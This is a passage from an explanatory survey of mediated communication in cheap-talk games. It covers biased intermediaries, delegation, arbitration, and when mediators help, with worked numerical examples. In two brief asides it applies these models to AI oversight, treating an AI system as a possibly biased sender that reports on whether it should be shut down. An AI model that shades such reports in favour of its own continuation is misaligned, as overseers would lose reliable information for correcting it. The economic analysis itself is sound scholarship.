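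But the result depends on how the intermediaries are arranged. Suppose two intermediaries, both with a bias of 0.80, hear the sender at the same time and report separately. The receiver can compare their reports and choose action 0 if they disagree. Both intermediaries want a much higher action, so neither wants to contradict the other, and both pass on the low report truthfully. This restores the outcome of direct talk but doesn't improve on it.

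These conclusions no longer hold when intermediaries randomise. A chain can help the receiver, the order of intermediaries can matter, and a more biased intermediary can be better than a less biased one. In the table for a sender with a bias of 0.3, for example, the receiver does better with an intermediary whose bias is −0.133 than with one whose bias is −0.100.

### A mediator biased in the same direction

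Ivanov also showed that a mediator can't help if they are unbiased, or if they lean the same way as the sender but less strongly. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction*, found that a mediator who leans the same way as the sender but more strongly can help when the receiver isn't sure of the mediator's bias.

In their model the state is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and the losses are the usual squared errors. Their conditions allow, for example, a sender with a bias of 0.6 and a mediator who is unbiased with probability 90% and otherwise has a bias of 1, where only the mediator knows which is the case.

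In direct talk, the sender can't reveal both state 0 and state 1. In state 0 the sender wants 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0, so it would claim the state was 1. At best, the parties can separate state 0 from the other three. The receiver then chooses 0 in state 0 and 2 otherwise, and the expected loss is 0.5.

With the mediator, the sender reports "0", "1", or "2 or 3". An unbiased mediator passes the report on, while a biased one changes "0" to "1" and "1" to "2 or 3", and leaves "2 or 3" unchanged. The receiver allows for this by choosing 0, 0.9 or 2.43 after hearing "0", "1", or "2 or 3", respectively.

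A sender in state 0 no longer wants to exaggerate. Reporting "1" would usually lead to 0.9, which is better for the sender than 0, but if the mediator were biased it would lead to 2.43, which is far too high. The sender's average loss would be 0.42 from reporting "1" and 0.33 from telling the truth. In state 1 the sender wants 1.6, which is closer to 0.9 than to 2.43, so the sender is honest there too. The receiver's expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

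Neither type of mediator is indifferent in this equilibrium, so neither has to randomise. The noise comes from the sender's and receiver's uncertainty about the mediator's type. If they knew the mediator was biased, the gain would disappear, because the mediator would pass on "1" and "2 or 3" as the same message. The receiver would then learn only whether the state was 0, as in direct talk.

Mechtenberg and Münster give sufficient conditions for a gain but don't fully characterize when one exists. In their setting, direct talk fails completely when the sender's bias is above 1, and the mediator can't help there either. The neutral mediator and the oppositely biased one in the standard model don't have this limitation.

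### How far to rely on an indifferent mediator

The accountant in the example with a bias of 0.3 has to change exactly 7 high reports in 52, but has no reason to choose that number over any other. Ambrus and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria like this can look too contrived for anyone to play.

Their defence uses a standard argument called purification. Wolitzky defines a mixed equilibrium as purifiable if it is the limit of pure equilibria in games where each party's payoffs have small, independent disturbances. Ambrus and colleagues apply this to the intermediary's bias. Suppose the adviser and client know only that the accountant's bias is somewhere between −0.143 and −0.123, with all values equally likely. In equilibrium, accountants with biases below about −0.141, about 10% of them, change every high report to a low one, and the others change none. The client can't tell which kind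 they have, so the accountant seems to them to randomise. The expected loss is 0.0702, almost the same as before, and practically no accountant is indifferent.

So the equilibrium doesn't require the parties to know the mediator's bias exactly, or the mediator to care about getting the odds right. Wolitzky doubts that some other cheap-talk equilibria would pass this test. If the sender's preferences over actions don't depend on the state, an informative equilibrium may need the sender to randomise differently in different states. A slight private preference for one action could then determine the message in every state, so the message would carry no information. The accountant, by contrast, only has to change the right share of one kind of report.

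Purification doesn't explain how the parties would arrive at the equilibrium, and small departures from it tend to grow. Suppose the accountant changes only 5% of high reports. A client who knows this responds to a low recommendation with 0.19. After a high report the accountant wants 0.433, which is closer to 0.567 than to 0.19, so the accountant would rather change none. If the accountant changes 30% of them, the client responds to a low recommendation with 0.40, and the accountant would rather change all of them. Allowing advisers to adjust their reports doesn't reverse either tendency. These tendencies lead the accountant either to relay every report unchanged or to make the same recommendation every time, and in both cases an adviser with a bias of 0.3 can't inform the client.

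A neutral mediator bound by an announced rule doesn't have this problem, because the mediator's own preferences don't matter. The jointly controlled lottery is also more robust. The parties are indifferent between the nine numbers, but the odds hold as long as one of them picks at random. A party who picked predictably would let the other decide whether the talk continued, and the two often disagree about that. When the state is 0.5, for example, the adviser gets exactly the action they want if the talk ends, but the client would learn more if it continued.

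### Mediators facing a sender who can commit

Strategic mediators can also matter in Bayesian persuasion, where the sender commits to a rule for turning states into messages. The mediator can only blur the information the sender provides. This can't help the sender, who could commit to any useful blurring alone, but it may help the receiver.

Suppose 30% of a company's products are good. A customer gains 1 from buying a good product, loses 1 from buying a bad one, and buys if the product is at least as likely to be good as bad. The company wants to sell as much as possible, so it designs a test that passes every good product and three in seven of the bad ones. Half the products that pass are good, so the company sells 60% of its products and the customer gains nothing on average.

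Now the results go to a magazine editor, who knows how the test works and can publish or withhold them. The editor gains 1 when a customer buys a good product but loses 3 when a customer buys a bad one, so the editor publishes the results only if a product that passes has at least a 3/4 chance of being good. The company therefore has to make the test stricter, so that only one in seven bad products passes. It then sells 40% of its products, and the customer gains 0.2 on average. An editor with the same preferences as the customer would have been willing to publish the original results, which would have given the customer an average gain of zero.

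In *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022) use this order of moves, in which each mediator sees the rules chosen by the sender and any earlier mediators. They find that one mediator never makes the sender better off than persuading the receiver directly, but adding a second can make the sender better off than with the first alone. The first mediator may hold back from blurring a message because the second would then blur it further. With two mediators, the sender may also need more messages than there are states, which never happens with one.

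In *Mediated Persuasion* (Kosenko, 2020), the mediator chooses a rule at the same time as the sender, without seeing the sender's. The sender again never benefits, but the receiver does when the mediator wants to reveal more than the sender does, though not everything. Arieli and colleagues note that this timing brings the model closer to cheap talk, since the model always has an equilibrium that conveys nothing.

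Mediators may also have private information. Murra-Anton and Serrano (2023), in *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication*, find that this information can help the receiver only if it passes a test of accuracy that they call its autarky value. The same information doesn't help the receiver if the sender communicates it.

Arieli and colleagues also assume that mediators blur a message only if they strictly gain from doing so. They need this assumption to handle special cases with two or more mediators. But under this assumption, the cautious accountant would pass on every high report, and the adviser with a bias of 0.3 would have no reason to admit to a low state.

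## How large the gain is, and when letting the sender decide is better

Noisy channels, longer conversations and mediators can at best reduce the receiver's expected loss to b(1 − b)/3. For most biases, this is only a little better than direct talk. A receiver who can let the sender choose the action will usually do much better that way.

The table compares the receiver's expected loss under four arrangements. The sender can choose any action under free delegation, but only actions up to 1 − b under capped delegation.

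| Bias b | Direct talk | Best mediator | Reduction from mediation | Free delegation | Capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.6% | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 2.7% | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 12% | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 16% | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 4% | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

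### How much a mediator adds

When the adviser's bias is 0.10, the best mediator reduces the client's typical error, measured as the square root of the expected loss, only from 17.6 to 17.3 percentage points of their savings.

The gain is largest at b = 1/4, where direct talk stops conveying information but a mediator can still remove a quarter of the loss. As b rises above 1/4, the loss without a mediator stays at 1/12 while the mediator removes less of it, until the gain reaches zero at b = 1/2.

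When the bias b is below 1/4, the mediator's gain over direct talk rises and falls as the bias changes. The gain is zero at 1/8, 1/18 and so on, and it has a local peak at each bias where the number of intervals direct talk can support falls by one, such as 1/12 and 1/24. At these peaks the loss from direct talk is exactly b/3, and the mediator removes a share b of it, which is 8.3% at 1/12 and 4.2% at 1/24. At all other biases the share is smaller than b, so with a bias of 0.10, no mediator can remove more than a tenth of the loss.

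The sender's loss falls by the same amount as the receiver's, but it starts out larger, so at b = 1/4 it falls by only 14%.

### The best rule when the receiver is bound

Goltsman and colleagues compared mediation with binding arbitration, in which a neutral third party hears the sender's report and announces an action that the receiver has to take. The sender still needs a reason to be honest, but the receiver no longer needs a reason to obey. An arbitrator can therefore copy any mediator, so arbitration is never worse than mediation.

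For biases up to 1/2, the best arbitrator gives the sender their favourite action unless it is above 1 − b, in which case the action is 1 − b. This doesn't require an arbitrator, since the receiver can let the sender choose any action up to 1 − b. Melumad and Shibano found in 1991 that this was the best rule without randomness, and Goltsman and colleagues later proved that random rules can't do better.

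With a bias of 0.10, the client lets the adviser put up to 90% of their savings into stocks. If the right share is below 80%, the adviser chooses 10 percentage points too much, for a loss of 0.01. If it is above 80%, the adviser chooses 90%, which is the average of the remaining range, and the client loses 0.0033 on average. The same calculation for any bias gives

expected loss = (1 − 2b) · b² + 2b · (2b)²/12 = b² − 4b³/3

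The best cap equals the average of the states in which it constrains the sender. A cap of 1 − b meets this condition because it constrains the sender when the state is between 1 − 2b and 1, and these states average 1 − b.

The client doesn't have to get the cap exactly right. At a bias of 0.10, the best cap is 0.90, but the loss is only 0.0100 with a cap of 0.80 or with no cap. That is a third of the loss with the best mediator.

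At this bias, the sender also does much better under capped delegation, with an expected loss of 0.0027, than with the best mediator, with an expected loss of 0.0400. But the sender would prefer no cap. Goltsman and colleagues note that the two parties no longer rank all rules the same way when the receiver is bound.

### Why noise helps only if the receiver can disobey

A mediator's noise changes what the receiver infers from a low recommendation, which makes the receiver willing to take a higher action. If the receiver is bound by an arbitrator's decision, their inferences don't affect the action, so the arbitrator can give the lowest type action b without hiding anything.

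The arbitrator can use randomness to deter exaggeration, but the added risk can hurt the receiver more than the change in actions helps. The parties can't pay each other, so the arbitrator can make a tempting report less attractive only by making its outcome riskier. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and the arbitrator wants to lower the average action by 0.05 in all states below 0.2. That change alone would reduce the receiver's expected loss by 0.0055. But senders in those states would now like to exaggerate slightly, so the arbitrator has to add more risk to each higher report. The risk also has to remain in all states above 0.2, or the sender at 0.2 would claim a slightly higher state. In total, the risk increases the receiver's expected loss by at least 0.018, more than three times the gain.

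Goltsman and colleagues found that every change of this kind loses more than it gains when the bias is at most 1/2. Kovac and Mylovanov (2006), in *Stochastic Mechanisms in Settings without Monetary Transfers*, showed that the best binding rule also has no randomness under broader conditions, with quadratic losses and a regularity condition on the bias and the distribution of states. They also give an example outside these conditions in which random rules do strictly better and can get arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome.

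The receiver also needs to know how likely the different states are. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that a receiver who knows nothing about these probabilities should commit to a random delegation rule. This receiver doesn't need to know the exact bias, because a rule designed for the largest possible bias also protects them against smaller ones.

### Delegation compared with communication

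Under free delegation the sender always chooses θ + b, so the receiver loses b². This is less than b(1 − b)/3 when 3b is less than 1 − b, which means that free delegation beats the best mediator whenever b is below 1/4. Capped delegation beats the best mediator at every bias between 0 and 1/2, because the difference between their losses is

b(1 − b)/3 − (b² − 4b³/3) = b(1 − 2b)²/3

which is positive everywhere in that range.

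In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a principal should delegate to a better informed agent instead of communicating with them directly, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

In the standard model, the loss from direct talk with N intervals is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. With two or more intervals, the second term alone is at least b², which is the loss from letting the sender decide. The receiver would therefore do better to delegate whenever direct talk conveys any information. When direct talk conveys nothing, unrestricted delegation is still better than an uninformed choice if b² is below 1/12, or equivalently if b is below the standard deviation of the state, about 0.289.

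If the client already knew that the right stock share was between 40% and 60%, the same adviser would be much less useful. The client's average loss would be 0.0033 from choosing 50%, compared with 0.01 from letting an adviser with a bias of 0.10 decide.

When the sender's bias b is small, the receiver loses far less by delegating the decision to the sender than by relying on direct talk. The loss is b² under delegation and about b/3 under direct talk, or 0.0001 and 0.0033 when b is 0.01. The loss with the best mediator is also about b/3, so noise doesn't remove most of the loss from coarse reports.

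Delegation can also change whether the receiver wants to publish a forecast of the bias. Suppose again that the bias will be 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability and neither party knows which. With the best mediator, the receiver gained by publishing an accurate forecast. Jain and Roy ask whether receivers who commit to an action rule would still want to blur such information, and with these two biases they would. Under capped delegation, the expected loss is 0.0313 with the forecast and 0.0293 without it. A sender who doesn't know the bias adds 0.2 every time, which gives a smaller average squared error than adding 0.1 half the time and 0.3 the other half.

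### When communication is better than delegation

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that letting the sender choose freely within an interval is the best delegation rule when the parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. But their preferences may agree in some states and clash in others. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, study a manager who has to choose between three projects and a worker who knows which of four states is true. In one version, the probabilities and payoffs are as follows, with the manager's payoff first:

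| State | Probability | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 40% | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

Letting the worker choose freely gives the manager 60 on average, which is less than the 64 from always choosing A. The best form of delegation lets the worker choose only between A and B and gives the manager 70.

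Direct talk can give the manager 75, in an equilibrium where the worker is honest in the first three states. In state 4, the worker claims state 2 with probability 6/11 and state 3 otherwise. The manager follows claims of states 1 and 2, but after a claim of state 3, the manager chooses C with probability 7/11 and A with probability 4/11. The risk of getting A, which gives the worker only 10 in state 4, keeps the worker from claiming state 3 every time. Delegation can't create this risk, because a worker who makes the decision would always pick C or, if C is ruled out, B.

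When subjects played the game in a laboratory, managers who could delegate the decision kept it in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on the probability of state 4.

Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, showed that communication can also be better than delegation, reversing Dessein's ranking, if the receiver limits how precise the sender's information is. Suppose the adviser with a bias of 0.10 can find out only which fifth of the range contains the right stock share. An adviser who learns that it is in the lowest fifth expects it to be 0.1 and wants the client to choose 0.2. If the client chooses the midpoint of the reported fifth, a truthful report leads to 0.1 and reporting the next fifth up leads to 0.3. Both are equally far from 0.2, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. The same holds for the other fifths.

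The client's expected loss is then 0.0033, compared with 0.0087 under capped delegation. This arrangement would not work if the adviser knew the exact state, because the adviser would want to report the next fifth whenever the state was in the upper half of a fifth.

### What each arrangement requires

Delegation works only if the receiver will not overrule the sender. When the adviser with a bias of 0.10 chooses 50%, the client can work out that the right share is 40% and would like to switch to that. If the adviser expects to be overruled, the choice of 50% becomes a cheap-talk message, and the loss is 0.0308, as in direct talk.

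Dessein found that keeping even a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. But *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (2004) points out that people can rarely transfer authority completely in practice. A manager who has delegated a decision can often take it back.

A receiver who can't promise to accept the sender's choice may still be able to rule out some actions in advance. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, studied this weaker kind of commitment, in which the receiver hears a report and then picks the best action from a restricted set. Suppose the bias is 1/4 and the client has arranged to be able to hold only 31.25% or 68.75% in stocks. The adviser says whether the right share is below 25%:

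- If it is, the client expects 12.5% and chooses 31.25%, the closer of the two.
- If it isn't, the client expects 62.5% and chooses 68.75%.

At the boundary, the adviser wants 50%, halfway between the two options, so the adviser reports honestly. The client's expected loss is 0.048, compared with 0.0625 under either free delegation or the best mediator. Both options are higher than the client would like after hearing the report, which makes honesty more acceptable to the adviser. Kolotilin and colleagues found that every decision the receiver keeps in the best equilibrium is also higher than the receiver would like given the report.

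With a mediator, the receiver gives up no control in advance and can reject any recommendation. Keeping the decision raises their expected loss by b(1 − 2b)²/3 compared with capped delegation. This difference is largest, about 0.025, at a bias of 1/6. They might accept the larger loss if the decision is too important to hand over, as it could be when an AI system reports on whether it should be shut down.

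The gain requires that nobody can tamper with the channel. If the sender could tell that a message had been garbled and resend it, the errors would disappear. If the receiver could look up the original report, they would act on it instead of the recommendation. At a bias of 0.3, the sender would then stop admitting when the state is low, and the receiver's loss would rise from 0.070 back to 0.083.

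## When a mediator helps and when it cannot

In the standard model, the sender's bias is the same in every state, and its size alone determines how much a mediator can help. Many conflicts don't fit this model. The sender may have a reason to lie in only one state, or may want the same action in every state, and the receiver may have only two actions to choose from. A mediator helps a lot in some of these conflicts and cannot help in others.

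### When the sender would lie in only one state

Suppose a manager must decide how many jobs to cut in a department. The department has either the right number of staff or 100 too many, and only its head knows which. In units of 100 jobs, the manager wants to cut 0 if the department is well staffed and 1 if it is overstaffed. The head wants to cut 0.2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Losses are again squared distances, so the manager's best cut equals the probability that the department is overstaffed.

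If the manager believed every report, the head of an overstaffed department would lie, because 0 is closer to 0.3 than 1 is, but the head of a well-staffed department would tell the truth. Mitusch and Strausz (2004), in *Mediation in Situations of Conflict and Limited Commitment*, analyse such conflicts, where only one type of sender is tempted to lie. They measure the conflict by π, the prior probability that the sender is that type.

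With π at 30%, the best outcomes for the manager in 100 departments are:

| | Direct talk | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Well staffed, no cut | 25 | 50 |
| Well staffed, cut anyway | 45 | 20 |
| Overstaffed, cut | 30 | 30 |
| Size of the cut | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Manager's expected loss | 0.18 | 0.12 |

In both arrangements, some well-staffed departments have to be passed off as overstaffed. Otherwise, a report of overstaffing would lead to a cut of 1, and nobody would make it. The arrangements differ in who does the passing off. In direct talk, the heads of well-staffed departments must sometimes make the false claim themselves, and they will do so only if they are indifferent between the cut that follows it and no cut. They want a cut of 0.2, so the cut after the claim can't be more than 0.4. The manager will choose 0.4 only if 45 of the 70 heads of well-staffed departments claim to be overstaffed.

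With a mediator, the heads of well-staffed departments don't have to be indifferent between the two reports. All heads report honestly, and the mediator changes two in seven reports of "well staffed" to "overstaffed". An honest head of a well-staffed department still gets no cut most of the time, which is better than the certain cut of 0.6 that follows a report of "overstaffed". The only limit now is what the heads of overstaffed departments will accept. They want a cut of 0.3 and will accept up to 0.6. Fewer well-staffed departments therefore have to be passed on as overstaffed, and the mediator reveals twice as many of them.

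The manager's loss is 0.6π with direct talk and 0.4π with a mediator, as long as each method works. Direct talk stops working when π reaches 0.4, because the manager would then cut at least 0.4 even without a report. The mediator stops helping at 0.6 for the same reason.

| Share overstaffed (π) | No information | Direct talk | Mediator | Gain from the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
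| 30% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The gain rises and then falls in the general model too. Mitusch and Strausz infer that if mediators cost something, people will hire them only for intermediate levels of conflict. In this example, a mediator who cost 0.03 would be worth hiring when between 15% and 54% of departments were overstaffed.

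A mediator cannot help with two other kinds of conflict. If neither type would lie, direct talk already reveals the state. If the head wanted the larger cut exactly when the manager wanted the smaller one, no rule could get useful information from the head, even if the manager could commit to following it.

In the conflicts where a mediator helps, the manager would do even better by committing to a response in advance. A manager who could promise to respond to the two reports with −0.12 (12 new jobs) and 0.72 would have a loss of only 0.034. No mediator can achieve this, because a manager who is free to choose would never hire people for a well-staffed department.

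Longer conversations are less useful here than in the standard model, where two rounds can match the best mediator if the bias is at most 1/8. To match the mediator in this example, a conversation would always have to end with a cut of 0 or 0.6. Whatever the outcome of the last lottery, the head's final statement would then lead to one of the same two cuts, so the parties could leave out the lottery. Repeating this argument removes every lottery and leaves a single round of direct talk, which can't match the mediator. Mitusch and Strausz prove this for conversations with a limited number of rounds, under a condition on risk attitudes that squared losses satisfy.

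They also point out that mediators could be bribed. Once the mediator has heard the report, the manager would pay to learn it, and a small bribe might be enough. They conjecture that mediators who earn fees from many clients would refuse, to protect their reputations, but don't prove it.

### Where direct talk fails completely

When between 40% and 60% of departments are overstaffed, direct talk conveys nothing but a mediator still helps. The same is true in the standard model at biases from 1/4 to 1/2. For the more general Crawford–Sobel framework, Ivanov (2014), in *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk*, gives a simple condition for mediation to beat an uninformed decision, and uses it to identify conflicts of interest where mediation helps but direct talk conveys nothing. The condition extends both the two-type result and Ambrus and colleagues' result for biased intermediaries.

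Ivanov also connects the conditions under which mediation is useful to those for delegation and arbitration. In the standard model, mediation, capped delegation and arbitration all stop being useful when the bias reaches 1/2.

### When the receiver has only two actions

If the receiver can only choose between two actions and knows nothing about the state beyond what they hear, a mediator can't improve on direct talk for either party.

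When there are only two actions, A and B, a sender cares only about the probability of A. In each state, the sender wants that probability to be either as high or as low as possible. For senders to report honestly, the mediator must therefore give everyone who wants A the highest probability of A that any report leads to, and everyone who wants B the lowest. Otherwise, some senders would do better by copying another sender's report. So the mediator can convey at most whether the sender wants A or B, possibly with noise.

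Direct talk can convey the same split without the blur. Suppose that the receiver is willing to follow the mediator. The share of senders who want A is then larger after a recommendation of A than after a recommendation of B. The receiver's average gain from choosing A instead of B changes in a straight line with this share. It is at least zero at the larger share and at most zero at the smaller one, so it can't be negative when the share is 100% or positive when the share is 0%. The receiver is therefore also willing to choose A whenever the sender asks for A, and B whenever the sender asks for B. Every sender gets the action they want, and the receiver no longer suffers from the mediator's errors. (A sender who is indifferent between the actions could get a probability in between, but would be equally willing to ask directly for the action that suits the receiver.)

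The result covers only the sender and the receiver. A third party affected by the decision can gain from a mediator even when the receiver has only two actions. Suppose an investor is deciding whether to fund a project, which is strong or weak with equal probability. The investor gains 1 from funding a strong project and loses 2 from funding a weak one. The founder wants funding only if the project is strong, since running a weak one would waste several years. Direct talk therefore reveals whether the project is strong, and the investor funds half of all projects.

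The town where the projects are based would like the investor to fund more of them. A mediator can achieve this by recommending funding after every report of a strong project and half of the reports of a weak one. Two-thirds of the recommended projects are strong, so the investor breaks even and is willing to follow the recommendation. The founder of a weak project would rather not be funded, but still reports honestly because claiming that the project was strong would make funding certain. The investor now funds 75% of projects. The town gains, but the investor's average gain falls from 0.5 to 0, and founders of weak projects are also worse off.

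The argument fails with three actions. In the pigeon game, the sender and receiver both gain from noise because the receiver has a safe action as well as the two risky ones. The number of actions can therefore matter as much as the degree of conflict, including for an overseer who can only shut an AI system down or leave it running.

### When the receiver knows something too

A receiver with only two actions can have many possible responses if it has private information. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, study a receiver who accepts or rejects a proposal and has a private alternative. In one example, an innovator offers a firm a bundle of projects. The firm values the bundle more if it knows which projects will pay off, because it can then put its effort into those. It accepts if the bundle seems better than its alternative, but the innovator knows only how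 likely different alternatives are.

The innovator always wants acceptance, so every report must give the same overall chance of it. In direct talk, the chance must also be the same after every message. A mediator can combine a message that makes acceptance likely with another that makes it unlikely. Corrao and Dai give conditions under which, for some prior beliefs, such mediation leaves both parties better off than any direct talk. So the two-action result doesn't hold for every receiver with private information.

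But the firm's private information is about its own alternative, not the state. A receiver with private evidence about the state may respond to the same recommendation differently in different states, so two senders who both want A may prefer different reports. The step that limits the mediator to a two-way split then no longer holds, but this doesn't show that a mediator can help.

Even if the receiver has private evidence about the state, a mediator cannot help in the simplest case, where there are two states, the receiver wants A only in the good one, and the sender always wants A. If the mediator's messages are informative, an honest report of the good state must make favourable messages more likely than a report of the bad state would. A favourable message makes the receiver more willing to choose A whatever their own evidence is, so a sender in the bad state would claim that the state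 was good. With three or more states, it seems to be an open question whether private evidence about the state can make a mediator useful.

### When the sender wants the same thing in every state

A seller usually wants to sell as much as possible whether or not the product is right for the buyer. Economists say that such a sender has transparent motives. The sender has no reason to report one state rather than another, but Corrao and Dai show that a mediator can still help if the sender doesn't always want to push the receiver's belief in the same direction.

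In their main example, a product suits either general users or specialists, and only the seller knows which. There are two general users and one specialist. Each of them buys if they think there is at least a 1/3 chance that the product suits them. If μ is the probability that it suits specialists, the seller's sales are:

- 2 when μ is below 1/3, because only the general users buy
- 3 when μ is between 1/3 and 2/3
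- 1 when μ is above 2/3, because only the specialist buys

Suppose that 20% of products suit specialists. Without communication, the seller sells 2 units, and direct talk can't raise this. An online platform can do better by turning the seller's reports into public messages. Out of 15 products, the best rule for the seller leads to the following:

| Message | Suit general users | Suit specialists | Belief μ | Sales of each |
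|---|---|---|---|---|
| "General" | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Could be either" | 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 3 |
| "Specialist" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the seller reports a general product, the mediator sends the first message two-thirds of the time and the second otherwise, for average sales of 2.33. If the seller reports a specialist product, the mediator sends the second message two-thirds of the time and the third otherwise. Sales again average 2.33, so the seller has no reason to lie. The message "specialist" reduces the seller's sales, but without it, every seller would claim to have a specialist product.

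All reports must give the seller the same average payoff because the seller's ranking of them doesn't depend on the state. An honest report that the product suits specialists makes messages with a high μ more likely. If the seller's payoff tended to be higher at a high μ, this report would give the seller a higher average payoff than the other one, and if it tended to be lower, a lower average payoff. So honesty requires the seller's payoff and the buyers' belief μ to be uncorrelated. Let p be the prior probability that the product suits specialists, and v the seller's payoff after a message. Reporting "specialist" gives the seller E[vμ]/p on average. This equals the overall average E[v] only if E[vμ] = pE[v], so the covariance of v and μ must be zero.

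With a mediator, the seller's payoff can vary even though its correlation with the buyers' belief must be zero. An earlier version of *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2024) compares this to a regression line. If one plots the seller's payoff against the buyers' belief, the line through the points has to be flat, but the points can lie above and below it. With direct talk, all the points must lie on the line, because the seller picks the message and would never pick one with a lower payoff.

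The mediator gains only if the seller's payoff rises and then falls as the belief moves away from the prior in some direction. Here the payoff rises from 2 to 3 when μ reaches 1/3 and falls to 1 when μ is above 2/3. The platform uses the nearby belief as a reward and the distant one as a deterrent. A distant belief has more effect on the correlation, so the platform needs only one bad message for every six good ones.

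Suppose that 80% of products suit specialists. Direct talk gives the seller a payoff of 1. A belief between 1/3 and 2/3 would give 3, and a belief below 1/3 would give 2, which is still better than 1, so the platform has no deterrent and can't help. Corrao and Dai prove that this test is exact for almost all prior beliefs when the receiver has a finite number of actions. With two states, the test also implies that a mediator can't help a sender who simply wants the receiver to be as optimistic as possible.

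They find a similar pattern in lobbying. A lobbyist ranks several new policies and likes the status quo least. A policymaker will adopt a policy only if fairly sure that it fits the state of the world. Except at some borderline beliefs, a mediator helps the lobbyist whenever direct talk can't secure at least the lobbyist's second-favourite policy.

### How close a mediator comes to persuasion

If the platform could check the products itself, it would no longer need the message "specialist". It could label nine products "could be either" (the three for specialists and six for general users) and the other six "general". Average sales would rise to 2.6. This is Bayesian persuasion. It would fail without the check, because every seller would report a specialist product to be sure of selling 3.

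Corrao and Dai prove that a mediator for a sender with transparent motives can match persuasion only if direct talk can match it too. If some messages under a mediator's rule give the sender a higher payoff than others, someone able to verify the state could send those messages slightly more often and the others slightly less. Because payoffs and beliefs are uncorrelated, this change can leave the receiver's average belief the same, so the new rule is also possible and gives the sender a higher payoff. In the example, such changes lead from the platform's 8, 6 and 1 products to the 6, 9 and 0 under persuasion.

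Salamanca's four-action game, in which the sender did better with a mediator than with direct talk but worse than with persuasion, fits this pattern. *The value of mediated communication* (Salamanca, 2021) gives a general method for finding the mediator's best rule for the sender in finite games. The method assigns a weight to each temptation to lie and uses these weights to adjust the sender's payoffs. The value of the best rule is then found by applying the same geometric construction as in persuasion to the adjusted payoffs.

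The buyers' gain is less clear than the seller's. Their total benefit rises from 0.93 without communication to 1.02 with the platform. But direct talk has an equilibrium that gives them 1.03 while the seller still sells only 2 units on average. When fewer than a sixth of products suit specialists, the platform's rule is better for buyers than any direct talk.

### Who chooses the rule

In the standard model, the sender and receiver agree on the best rule before the state is known, but the manager and the department head don't. With 30% of departments overstaffed, the mediator reduces the manager's loss from 0.21 to 0.12 but raises the head's from 0.007 to 0.079. Heads of both kinds of department would rather the manager knew nothing and cut 0.3.

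With two states and squared losses, let r be the change in the sender's preferred action between the states divided by the change in the receiver's. If a rule lowers the receiver's expected loss by some amount, it lowers the sender's by 2r − 1 times that amount. In the standard model, r is 1, so both gain equally. The department head's preferred cut moves from 0.2 to 0.3 while the manager's moves from 0 to 1, so r is 0.1 and the head loses 0.8 for every 1 that the manager gains.

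Salamanca's *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* compares mediators who choose the rule to suit one party or the other. If r is above 1/2 and lying is not too likely, both mediators choose the same rule. If r is below 1/2, a mediator who serves the sender passes on no information. Salamanca relates this to Isak Svensson's statistical study of civil wars, which found that mediators who favoured the government were effective but those who favoured the rebels had no significant effect.

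The sender may also be able to refuse mediation. Suppose the head of a well-staffed department wants to hire 70 people, so their preferred action is −0.7 instead of 0.2. The manager's best rule stays the same, but mediation now reduces this head's loss from 1.00 to 0.83. The head of an overstaffed department is still worse off with mediation, but if only that head refused, the refusal would reveal that the department is overstaffed and lead to a cut of 1, so both heads accept. In the original example, mediation makes both heads worse off, so a refusal need not reveal anything, and Salamanca expects them to refuse.

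The same need for secrecy arises when the sender chooses the rule after learning the state. In the original example, both types can propose a mediator who says nothing. When the head of a well-staffed department wants to hire, the two types disagree. Any workable rule can then be an equilibrium, so Salamanca asks which would survive if the sender could argue for a different one.

Under one test, the sender can say "my department is well staffed", and the manager believes this if only the head of a well-staffed department would gain from being believed. With a cut of 0, that head's loss would be 0.49, lower than under any workable rule, so the test rejects every workable rule. A weaker test leaves only the rule that is best for that head, which in this case is the one the manager would have chosen.

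Theory doesn't always single out one rule, even when the sender could credibly reveal everything. In one of Salamanca's examples, the receiver wants an action of 0.5 in the lower state and 3 in the higher one, while the sender wants 1 and 2. The higher state has a 10% chance. The sender wouldn't lie in either state to a mediator who passed on every report. But compared with full disclosure, the sender does better in the higher state and no worse in the lower one if the mediator always recommends 1.5 in the higher state and sometimes does in the lower one. In the lower state, the sender would prefer silence. Mixing this rule with silence is a compromise, and any mixture with up to a 57% chance of silence passes Salamanca's tests.

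A sender with transparent motives doesn't face this problem. For the sender to report honestly, every type must get the same expected payoff, so the types have no reason to disagree about the best rule. Corrao and Dai cite a result by Koessler and Skreta that such a sender can do equally well whether it chooses the rule before or after learning the state.

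## What laboratory experiments found

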